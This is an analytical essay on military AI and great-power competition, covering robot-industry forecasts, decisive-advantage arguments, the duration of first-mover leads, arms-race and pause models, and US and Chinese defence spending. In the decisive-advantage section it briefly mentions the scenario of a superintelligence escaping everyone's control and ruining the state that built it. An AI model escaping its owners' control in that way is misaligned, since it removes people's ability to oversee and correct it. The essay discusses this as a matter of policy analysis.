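| Denain and Rivière | Demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027, and ordinary managers and workers run the factories | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, possibly 5 to 10 million |
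| *The industrial explosion* | AI first directs human workers, then robots build robots | About ten times today's physical output from better direction, then robot numbers double roughly once a year |
| Binder | AI can do all human work, with no new technology | Several years for the first doubling of output, and later about one doubling a year |

The tenfold gain in *The industrial explosion* comes from multiplying together workers who are twice as productive, organisations that are three times better run and twice as many people in manual jobs. These are rough guesses, so the errors compound. The last doubling in the number of robots took six years.

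Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses better data. The US government publishes tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. American military planners used such tables after the Second World War to study how fast industry could remobilise. Binder treats robots and chips as two more products of this system, then calculates how fast it could grow if it reinvested nearly everything it made. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If machines could staff them, Binder calculates that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

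Reaching that speed would take time because the economy now has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. This growth depends on AI that can do any work a person can do at a competitive cost. He says current systems are not close to that, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

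Historical cases also suggest a delay of years. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, but synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing to a full industry. Artillery shell production in the United States and the European Union was flat before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and then grew about 70 percent a year. Denain and Rivière also find that a shortage of a single kind of part could limit robot production. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that let a small fast motor lift a heavy limb, and current world output of some types is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

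With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Americans can shorten this to between six and ten months by converting an existing car plant. If Chinese and American models stay within months of each other, cheap robot labour will probably help China more, at least at first, because China can build factories faster and already makes many of the parts. AI that works in factories would then increase the value of China's lead in construction.

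### The argument for a decisive advantage

Some people expect a lead in AI to outweigh all of this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, considers what would happen if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, rather than a single new weapon.

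The argument is that AI becomes good enough to do AI research, so a small lead grows instead of shrinking. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, and may produce a cyberweapon that can disable a country's infrastructure or an impenetrable missile defence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also remove the protection that deterrence gives those rivals. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that seeks a strategic monopoly.

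Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more confident version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Amadori and colleagues quote his view that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI began improving itself quickly, because the leader might have vastly superhuman systems while its rival's were roughly human-level. He expected armies without superintelligence to be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He also answered the objection about missile stocks by imagining robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy fires.

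If AI can supply the complements as well, a state could have worse data, weaker staffs and less industry than its rival and still win. Its AI would make up for the data with better inference, do the work of the staffs and design a new industry, but it would also have to obey its owners. Amadori and colleagues point out that belief in this obedience separates people who expect dominance from people who expect a superintelligence to escape everyone's control and ruin the state that built it.

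Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards, but he also had tens of thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic had already killed much of the city, so the comparison supports their argument less than it seems to. Lindsay treats such lopsided contests as rare exceptions, because armies normally adapt to new weapons. But proponents of the decisive-advantage argument think armies would have very little time to adapt.

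Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend on the capability of a state's AI systems and on the number of chips available to run them. Chips are therefore a complement too, and because they are made in factories and need electricity, a state that relies on AI instead of industry shifts its dependence from missile plants to chip plants and power stations.

### What each side has to assume

The formula that combines prediction (P) with everything else (A) shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose State 1 is far ahead in AI, with a P of 100 and an A of 1. State 2 has ordinary AI but more of everything else, with a P of 10 and an A of 3.

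| Assumption | State 1's output | State 2's output | State 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = ½ | 1.98 | 4.62 | 30% |
| σ = 2 | 30.25 | 5.99 | 83% |
| σ = ½, and State 1's AI has doubled its A twice | 7.69 | 4.62 | 63% |

In the second row, software replaces weapons and staffs directly, so the lead in AI decides the contest at once. This may be roughly true of hacking. The third row is the robot factory, where weapons remain essential but AI makes more of them. If State 1's A grew at the rate Binder expects for electricity, doubling in four years and again in the next two, and State 2 built nothing in the meantime, State 1 would catch up after about four and a half years.

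The weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe are the main reason to expect something closer to the first row. Jones gives an example from his own kind of work, where computers invert matrices quickly but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

Economists disagree about whether such limits prevent explosive growth or merely delay it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Binder's reply to the weak-link argument is that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers whom machines have replaced in the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people.

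The reply works well for jobs that people can learn in a few months, such as assembling a part that robots keep dropping. It works less well for an army short of experienced commanders, because analysts who have lost their jobs to software can't become colonels in a year. It doesn't apply to the three ministers, because adding 57 more people wouldn't help them agree sooner.

But a government needs to settle its aims only occasionally, however many targets its forces hit, so disagreement about aims would rarely slow the fighting. American forces continued to bomb Iran while the president's goals kept changing. A state with far better AI might therefore win nearly every battle even if its leaders lack good judgment, but still fail to achieve its aims.

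To gain a decisive advantage through factories, a state has to stay far ahead for several years, because the first doubling of production takes that long. Software might require a lead of only months, but it has to be able to reach the enemy's weak points. A rival could protect itself against a software attack fairly cheaply by keeping some paper maps, hand-aimed guns and radios that no computer controls.

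## How long a first mover keeps its lead

A state that gets ahead in military AI stays ahead until a rival copies what it has or finds a way around it. Copying requires everything the lead depends on, so it takes at least as long as the slowest item. Suppose the rival needs six months to get a similar model, two years to collect comparable data and five years to build a missile production line, and can work on all three at once. It will catch up in five years. But if it can build enough decoys in one year to make the leader waste its missiles, the lead lasts only a year.

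Length of lead = the shorter of the time to copy the slowest complement and the time to find a counter

This assumes that the rival notices the lead on the first day, which is likelier with ships than with good officers.

### Money and organisational change

A state can be the first to deploy a technology and still gain no lasting lead. Between 1850 and 1880 the French navy was the first to deploy an ironclad warship, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. As Larsen (2018) recounts in *Power and Arms*, the navy gained no lasting advantage over the British because the French disagreed about how to fit these ships into a strategy.

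Michael Horowitz explained such cases with "adoption-capacity theory" in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). A state adopting a military innovation has to pay for it and change its armed forces to suit it. The expense is easier to bear when a commercial market shares the cost of development, as it did with railways. Armed forces find it harder to change when the innovation threatens what they regard as their main job, or the people who hold their best posts. The expense and the difficulty of changing together affect who adopts the innovation and how long the first mover stays ahead.

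| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Spreads quickly, so the lead is short. AI example: software that sorts drone video | Newcomers adopt it and established forces struggle. Examples: suicide bombing, and perhaps drone swarms |
| **Expensive** | Rich states pull away from the rest. Example: nuclear weapons | Few states adopt it, and the others look for a counter or an ally. Example: carrier warfare |

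Suicide bombing is cheap, yet the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never took it up, while the younger al-Qaeda did. Horowitz thinks the older groups would have had to change too much about how they worked.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Early Maven was easy to adopt because software that analyzes drone video threatens nobody's career. Replacing crewed aircraft threatens pilots' careers, and the American military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz adds that software for managing a whole battle has few commercial equivalents, so a first mover could probably keep it to itself for longer.

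The US Army's experience with drones fits the theory well. In 2006 an aviation brigade in Iraq paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander says the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 to 2025 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that some units eventually left behind when they deployed. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), who served in one of the squadrons involved, blames a culture that saw drones as helpers for helicopter pilots and rewarded officers for persisting with a bad plan. The Army has also been slow to change outside aviation, taking 12 years to replace its fitness test.

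The Pentagon can also move fast. Scharre (2026) writes in *Losing the War of the Future*, in Foreign Affairs, that it fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half after the defence secretary made protection against roadside bombs a priority in 2007. But those vehicles, though expensive, required little organisational change, because soldiers rode in a safer lorry and otherwise fought much as before.

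### What electricity suggests about AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that states gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, can be used almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only after other things have changed to suit it. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Dafoe test the idea on the electrification of armed forces.

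Factories that swapped a central steam engine for an electric motor gained very little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, which in the United States happened mostly in the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, partly because captains used to being masters of their ships did not want orders from shore. Electricity's important military uses were mundane ones such as telegraphs, searchlights and central control of a ship's guns, although popular writers had expected death rays.

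Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but it had no leading electrical company and few technicians, and it imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned Russian marching orders from intercepted messages and captured about 100,000 men. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, spent the war breaking German ciphers and tracking German ships by radio.

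Russia might simply have been poor or badly run, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines. The comparison is imperfect because Russian submarines relied on German engines and suffered when the war cut off the supply. Russian generals also made other serious mistakes at Tannenberg. Still, the Russian case is reasonable evidence that an army cannot adopt a general-purpose technology much faster than the economy behind it.

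Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They also expect armed forces with access to many ordinary AI engineers to do better than those with a few elite ones. That forecast may become less accurate, because AI agents now write much of the software those engineers would have written, so a state may need fewer of them. But an agent can't close a headquarters or retire a type of helicopter, and militaries need changes like these to benefit from AI, just as factories had to rearrange their floors to benefit from electricity.

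Horowitz expects commercial technology to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army can own a technology without having adopted it widely, as when it has one dynamo but has not electrified. I think the evidence from 2026 supports both views, because AI models have spread within months but the ability to use them well has not.

### Why some weapons resist copying

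Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that they are harder to imitate than they were a century ago, despite globalisation and computer espionage. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that new weapons spread fairly smoothly among great powers, since each wants the best. The F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts and, by one count that Gross cites, about 8 million lines of code, over 50 times as many as the Apollo guidance computer. A spy who steals the drawings still lacks the experience of the engineers who made the parts work together.

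Their main modern example was China's difficulty in matching American jets, but China has narrowed that gap since they wrote. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and most outside estimates now put the J-20 fleet in the hundreds. A weapon that is very hard to copy may therefore give a lead of about a decade over a rival as rich as China.

Simple weapons protect a first mover's lead far less. SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to make LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone. According to Steckler, LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later.

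Like the Shahed, an AI model is easier to copy than the F-35. In one respect it is even easier to copy than the Shahed, because a copied file of weights is identical to the original. The system becomes more complex and harder to copy when an army connects the model to its sensors, weapons and procedures. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore probably applies to Maven as a working system, but hardly at all to the models inside it.

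### The Dreadnought: a lead of three years

Britain completed the battleship HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every other battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own, which formed the largest fleet.

Germany's first equivalent of the Dreadnought, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after the British ship. Germany already had the steelworks, gunmakers and shipyards it needed, so copying took little longer than designing and building a ship. Horowitz argues that the Dreadnought even helped Germany gain on Britain, because Germany had a smaller old fleet to abandon or rebuild.

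Britain did stay ahead in numbers, with 28 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 16 at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. That lead came from money and shipyards, which Germany could not match while it was also paying for a huge army. The new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which let Germany's fleet move between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing around Denmark. Widening the canal took from 1907 to 1914, more than twice as long as building the first ship.

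### The aircraft carrier: a lead of eighty years

Britain also invented the aircraft carrier. In July 1918 aircraft from HMS Furious bombed German airship sheds at Tondern, the first strike launched from a carrier. But the new Royal Air Force had taken over naval aviation that spring, and the navy didn't fully recover it until 1939. British admirals, whose navy led the world in battleships, mainly wanted aircraft to spot where their shells were landing.

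The American and Japanese navies expected to fight across the Pacific, far from any airfield, and came to treat the carrier as a moving airfield. The Americans used annual exercises to work out how to do this. In 1929 aircraft from the carrier Saratoga surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal in a mock raid. Captain Joseph Reeves had already found, on the small experimental carrier Langley, that crews could fly many more aircraft if they parked them on deck, whereas British crews took each aircraft below before the next landed. A 1926 law also reserved the command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation, which gave ambitious officers a reason to qualify. HMS Illustrious, which joined the British fleet in 1940, was designed for 36 aircraft, partly because of its heavy armour, while the American Enterprise usually carried more than 70.

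Japan was ahead of both Britain and the United States in carrier warfare in 1941, when it sent six carriers together to attack Pearl Harbor. It lost four of those six at Midway the following June. It also could not quickly replace its best aircrews, because its training schools were small and highly selective, while American schools were training thousands of naval pilots.

No other navy has matched American carrier aviation since. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. China bought an unfinished Soviet carrier in 1998 and commissioned its third carrier, its first with catapults, in November 2025. Britain kept inventing, producing the angled deck and the steam catapult in the early 1950s, but these helped the US Navy more than the Royal Navy because the Americans had far more carriers.

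Most rivals never tried to copy the carrier. Horowitz found that they preferred to counter it with submarines and anti-ship missiles. American carriers still have no equal at launching aircraft, but in a fight with China they may have to stay so far from the coast that this matters much less. No navy has tested that in battle, so it is unclear whether the American lead has lasted into its ninth decade or has already ended against China.

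### Copying times compared

| Complement | Time for a rival to copy | Visibility to rivals | How easily an enemy can counter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on a particular enemy | Months for drone warfare, years for things that change slowly, such as submarine noise | Partial: sensors are visible, archives are not | Easily, with decoys and new habits |
| Judgment written as rules | Days, if a spy steals them | Low | Easily, once the enemy knows the limits |
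| Judgment of experienced officers | Up to 20 years | Low until a war starts | With some difficulty, through hard moral choices, disinformation and pressure on allies |
| Cheap drones in bulk | Under a year for a design, about three years for mass production | High | With some difficulty, by jamming, cheap interceptors or cutting off parts |
| Advanced missiles | Three to seven years | Fairly high, through budgets and contracts | With some difficulty, by hitting radars and launchers |
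| Shipyards and heavy industry | A decade or more | Very high | With great difficulty in a short war |

Officers and heavy industry are the strongest basis for a long lead. Data are the weakest, because an enemy can make them obsolete without copying them. A lead can last even when rivals can see it. The United States watched Chinese shipyards grow for 20 years and built very little. For comparison, open-weight AI models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months for most of 2026.

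An army can close a gap in judgment in less than 20 years if it already has good officers and puts the right ones in charge. Napoleon crushed the Austrians in 1805 and the Prussians in 1806. Both then reformed their armies, borrowing heavily from the French, and with Russia they defeated him at Leipzig in 1813. China-US Focus uses this case to argue that latecomers can overtake the leader. Prussia took seven years, but its survival was at stake and it already had an able group of reformers in its army.

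### The United States, China, Russia and Ukraine

| State | What rivals would take longest to copy | Its scarcest complement | Time to fix the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Experience of large operations far from home | Long-range missiles and interceptors | Three to five years |
| China | Shipyards and factories | Senior officers who will act without orders | Ten to 20 years, perhaps less after a defeat |
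| Russia | Mass production of attack drones, with recent experience of using them | Advanced electronics and replacement bombers | Many years |
| Ukraine | Units that change their methods within months | Soldiers and interceptors | Depends largely on allies |

The American position is strongest in a short war against weak air defences, at least once factories have refilled the missile stocks. Getting enough cheap drones is also a problem. Under a programme called Replicator, the Pentagon promised several thousand autonomous weapons by August 2025 but delivered hundreds, most of them a model that costs roughly $100,000 each.

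China could replace losses fastest, and it also supplies its rivals. According to Steckler, Chinese drones hold 90 percent of the American commercial market. One manufacturer told him that building a drone in the United States costs about 100 times more, because American weapons are not allowed to contain Chinese parts. That figure sounds exaggerated, but building there surely does cost more, and an embargo would force American companies to build a supply chain during a war.

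Russia lacks China's manufacturing capacity and America's military reach. Its knowledge of drone warfare gives it an edge over NATO armies that have not fought such a war, but those armies can learn much of the same from Ukraine. Russia gets some of the American Nvidia processors in its drones through grey-market dealers, and better enforcement could interrupt that supply.

Ukraine has probably adapted the fastest of the four, though not from the beginning. Its senior commanders at first resisted small piloted drones and fibre-optic ones because they looked too crude, but gave way when front-line units demanded them. Its low production costs are hard for richer states to match. A Ukrainian electronics firm told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of the American wage. Ukraine's lead in adaptation has kept it in the war but has not won it, because the country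 lacks people, interceptors and money.

### Whether drones and AI level the field

Scharre thinks the era of American technological dominance is ending. Anybody can buy or copy a cheap drone, and Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, so every military will soon have tools like those the United States used over Iran. Although Iran was much weaker, it destroyed an E-3 early-warning aircraft, leaving the United States with 15, and hit five tanker aircraft. In Ukraine, a drone boat costing $300,000 can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. Foreign Policy's *How to Adapt in an Era of Algorithm Warfare* (2026) reports that a commercial drone with a $500 payload can disable a $5 million tank.

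He also cites a study by Stephen Biddle of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. If most wars are fought between sides with nearly equal equipment, the side that uses it better usually wins. This argument about skill is hard to reconcile with the idea of levelling. So is Scharre's view that computing power now has the role manufacturing had in the industrial age, since rich states have most of it.

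The opposing view is that AI helps those who are already strong. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that high computing costs could leave the best AI to the wealthiest countries. If prediction and weapons are strong complements, a state with twice as many weapons as its rival increases its advantage even when both get the same AI. The war in Ukraine may also give a misleading picture of drones. Justin Bronk, a British airpower analyst, points out in Foreign Affairs that they have been so effective partly because neither side controls the air and both have lost much of their armour. A force that controlled the air could bomb the drone crews and their supplies.

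By the April ceasefire in the Iran war, Iran had launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, killed seven American service members, and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. The United States had hit about 13,000 targets, which gave it an enormous advantage in the fighting itself. But Iran did far more damage to bases and aircraft than Iraq did in 2003, and it kept the strait closed. Cheap weapons seem to have made it easier for weak states to hurt strong ones, but not much easier to stop them. A government deciding whether to attack a weak state may care more about the added harm than about whether that state could stop it.

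### Evidence that would separate the two views

Ukraine could soon run the best test of whether AI replaces skill or makes it more valuable, because its units submit video of their strikes to earn points. Some drones now carry AI guidance modules that cost about $300. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If novice crews gain more hits from the modules than expert crews do, AI is replacing skill and Scharre's view looks better, but if the experts gain more, AI is making skill more valuable. Analysts would have to compare crews on similar parts of the front, since the best units often get the hardest sectors.

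Future air campaigns would provide a second test. If a middle-sized power uses an open-weight model to plan and carry out several hundred accurate strikes in a day against a defended country, the military gap between states is narrowing in more than drones. If only the United States, and perhaps China, can do that by 2030, then aircraft, crews and headquarters matter more than the software.

The Pentagon has committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 small drones by 2027, a little under $3,000 each if that money covers them all, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. Reaching those numbers would suggest that a rich state can overcome slow procurement by spending more once it decides to. Units would then have to train with the drones and reorganise around them, which the Army did not manage in the years it had the Shadow drone.

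## How the scarce complement shapes an arms race

The Pentagon is buying hundreds of thousands of small drones to make American troops safer. Chinese planners can't know how the United States will use them, so they will probably buy more drones and jammers, and American troops may end up no safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can happen even if neither government wants a war. Robert Jervis, who wrote the classic account in 1978, thought it was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

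An arms race is a spending contest. Suppose two states compete over something worth 100 a year to each, and each gets a share equal to its own spending divided by the total. If both spend 1, each gets 50 and is 49 better off. But either could raise its spending to 9 and get 90, leaving it 81 better off and its rival only 9 better off. The rival would then spend more too, and they would settle only when both were spending 25. Each would still get 50, but would be only 25 better off.

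Both would gain from an agreement to go back to 1, provided each could catch the other cheating. Suppose the agreement is to last ten years, and the honest side starts racing again as soon as it notices cheating. The cheating side would be 81 ahead in each year it stayed hidden and 25 ahead in each year afterwards, so cheating is worthwhile only if it can be hidden for more than about four years and three months. A government might well hide an AI programme or a large improvement in its army's officers for that long, but nobody could hide a new shipyard.

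Spending in an arms race can level off. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which hackers and defenders both invest in AI. If the contest has only one stable outcome, spending settles there from any starting point. In some versions of the model that outcome favours the defender, and in others both sides keep spending heavily.

### Which gains a rival has to answer

Suppose two armies are equal. For each, P (prediction) is 10 and A (weapons and everything else) is 1. The formulas for combining P and A and for dividing the contest show how one army is affected if the other doubles either input.

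| What the other army doubles | Share left, σ = ½ | Share left, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 49% | 37% |
| Everything else | 35% | 45% |

If prediction and weapons are strong complements (σ = ½), an army can almost ignore a rival that doubles its prediction, but it loses 15 points to one that doubles everything else. The security dilemma is then strongest over whichever input is scarce. If prediction can easily replace other inputs (σ = 2), a rival's better AI becomes the bigger threat. Nobody has measured σ, so a government that believes prediction can easily replace other inputs will race for AI models even if the two are in fact strong complements.

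### A race in models

Anyone can test an AI model that a company has released, but not one it has kept private, and nobody outside an army can see how well that army uses either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

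This kind of race rewards speed. If Chinese models trail American ones by six months and each army takes another six months to put a new model into service, American forces use a model that is six months better. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day deadline for fielding new models, the lead grows to 11 months. If China then does the same, the lead falls back to six, and both armies have one month to test each model instead of six. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that pressure to adopt AI quickly can make armed forces less willing to evaluate it and debate its use. Racing to adopt AI prediction can therefore damage judgment, its scarce complement.

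*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an arms race between two states, each of which values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In the model, a state that pauses to make its AI safer falls behind, so both cut safety work to the minimum.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, nearly level states tend to race, but a joint pause is easier to keep when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

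A simplified version of their model shows why. Let winning be worth 1, losing be worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe cost C. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 1 − W/2. If one races while the other pauses, assume it is sure to win unless catastrophe strikes, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15·C. Pausing is better if

C > (W/2 − 0.15)/0.15

If the loser gets nothing (W = 1), a state should pause only if a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If W is 0.7, the threshold falls to 1.3 times. If W is 0.3, pausing is better however mild the catastrophe, because the 15 percent chance of losing the prize already offsets the gain from racing. Scarce complements lower W, since the winner would still need missiles and officers to exploit its lead. But governments act on their own estimates of W, and the Department of War's January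 strategy describes an "AI arms race".

States might be able to verify a limit on training large models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The second processor could certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase the keys it uses to sign these certificates. The design is not yet secure against a determined government.

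Even a perfect version of the device would do little about the AI that armies already have, because Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it could govern only the most advanced AI. They also consider putting it in drones to certify limits on their behaviour, but an army could swap the chip once a war began.

### A race in munitions and factories

Rivals can watch missile production fairly well. The United States publishes how many missiles it plans to buy, and satellites can photograph new factories. China publishes much less. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies notes that undeclared research and classified programmes put Chinese military spending nearly a third above the official figure (FDD, 2026).

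Governments have verified limits on large weapons before. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked departing vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Limits on small drones would be much harder to verify because many workshops can assemble them from civilian parts.

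Limiting one weapon can also shift an arms race to another. In 1922 the five largest naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which were easy to count. They then competed in cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number.

If missiles are the scarce complement, a state needs to respond to a large increase in a rival's missiles. It usually has time to choose between building its own, hardening its bases and negotiating, because a new batch takes more than four years to arrive in full. The threat also depends on the type of missile. Short-range anti-ship missiles on Taiwan could sink an invasion fleet but couldn't reach Beijing, so in principle they threaten China less than American missiles that could reach it. China may disagree, because it claims Taiwan as its own territory.

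### A race in organisational quality

Before the October 1973 war, Israel knew a good deal about the missiles Egypt had bought from the Soviet Union, but it badly underestimated how well Egyptian troops had rehearsed crossing the Suez Canal. Outsiders can miss better training even when an army doesn't try to hide it, because they mostly see equipment.

Foreign analysts do have some clues about whether a rival's officers can use AI, such as purges, exercises and requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. The requests showed what the forces wanted and sometimes why, but not whether officers could use it. They are no longer available online.

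The victors of the First World War tried to limit the quality of the German army directly. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany to 100,000 soldiers, including at most 4,000 officers, and abolished its General Staff. The army continued the staff's work in a "Troop Office" and kept its best officers within the small quota. It is hard to imagine any state today agreeing to limit how well it trains its officers.

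Better judgment may provoke less of an arms race than any other military gain, because rivals may not notice it, and those that do can't produce experienced officers within a year. The danger is that a government may start a war against an army that is much better than it looks. But some improvements in judgment make both sides safer. For example, a headquarters that checks its target lists more carefully is less likely to bomb the wrong building in a crisis.

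### What the United States is buying

Washington has treated the race in AI models as the urgent one. In the January strategy, Hegseth created a board that meets monthly and can waive any internal rule that slows AI down, unless the law requires the rule. Any office that refuses the AI chief's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that don't make serious use of AI will have their funding reviewed.

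On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It directs agencies to buy the newest models from several vendors and ensure that no company can switch off a system that troops depend on. It also addresses the complements, requiring agencies to plan secure computing facilities, share data and models with each other, and set up a training curriculum.

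The memorandum makes assurance (checking that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars but, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, provides no money for it. They also complain that it names no office to run the work, which is slightly unfair because Trump did order intelligence and defence officials to write standard testing methods within 120 days.

The budget is a different matter, because much of the new money would go to weapons.

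| Part of the 2027 request | Amount | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | $76.3 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other autonomous systems | $54.6 billion | $0.23 billion |
| Readiness, including training and maintenance | $190 billion | Up nearly 20% |
| All defence | $1.5 trillion | Up about 42% |

The munitions figures come from Forecast International's *Inside the Pentagon's Historic $1.5 Trillion FY27 Budget Request* (2026), and the drone office figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The other two rows come from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

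The munitions request targets America's scarcest complement, but money can't produce missiles quickly. The Pentagon wants to buy 3,648 more Patriot and THAAD interceptors than it bought in 2026, and American factories would need about five years to make that many at present rates. The drone office would get more than 240 times its current budget in one year. It replaces Replicator, which fell far short of its target.

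Congress may not provide all the money. According to the Office of Management and Budget, $350 billion of the total depends on legislation outside the regular defence budget. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of the drone office's money would come this way, through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Passing such a bill will become much harder in January, when the Republicans lose control of Congress.

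### What China is buying

China announced a 2026 defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), up 7 percent. The budget has grown by 7 to 8 percent every year since 2016 (Free Malaysia Today, *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026*, 2026). Its priorities are changing, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 emphasises AI, unmanned systems and the networks that connect them (Nishanth P, *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*). In July Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" (Xinhua, *Xi Focus*, 2026).

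One of the procurement requests was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes another, for software based on DeepSeek's models to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Most of the contracts were small and ran for three to six months, so they were probably for prototypes.

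Many of the requests were for finding American ships and submarines, where the arms race is over data. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond with deception and other ways of defeating sensors. These measures are hard to verify or limit, because a navy that told its rival about its decoys would make them useless.

Probasco and colleagues also find that China's forces want AI decision support partly to make up for weaknesses in their officer corps. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's distrust of his commanders. He counted 45 articles in the armed forces' official newspaper that gave human commanders the final say over AI in 2018, and 153 in 2025. By August 2026 the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, was empty. In October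 the party formally expelled 16 senior officers, according to Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*.

Lim's counts reflect the official line, which may differ from what officers think or do. Still, China seems to be investing in AI prediction, which is abundant, in the hope that it will replace officers' judgment, which is scarce. If judgment and prediction are complements, this will disappoint Xi, because officers who are afraid to decide can't do much with better options. The approach would work better for an attack planned years in advance.

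### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre has argued that military competition over AI is an ordinary security dilemma rather than an arms race. As *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises his case, AI is a general-purpose technology that nobody can count the way they count weapons, and military spending on it has grown far more slowly than spending in real arms races.

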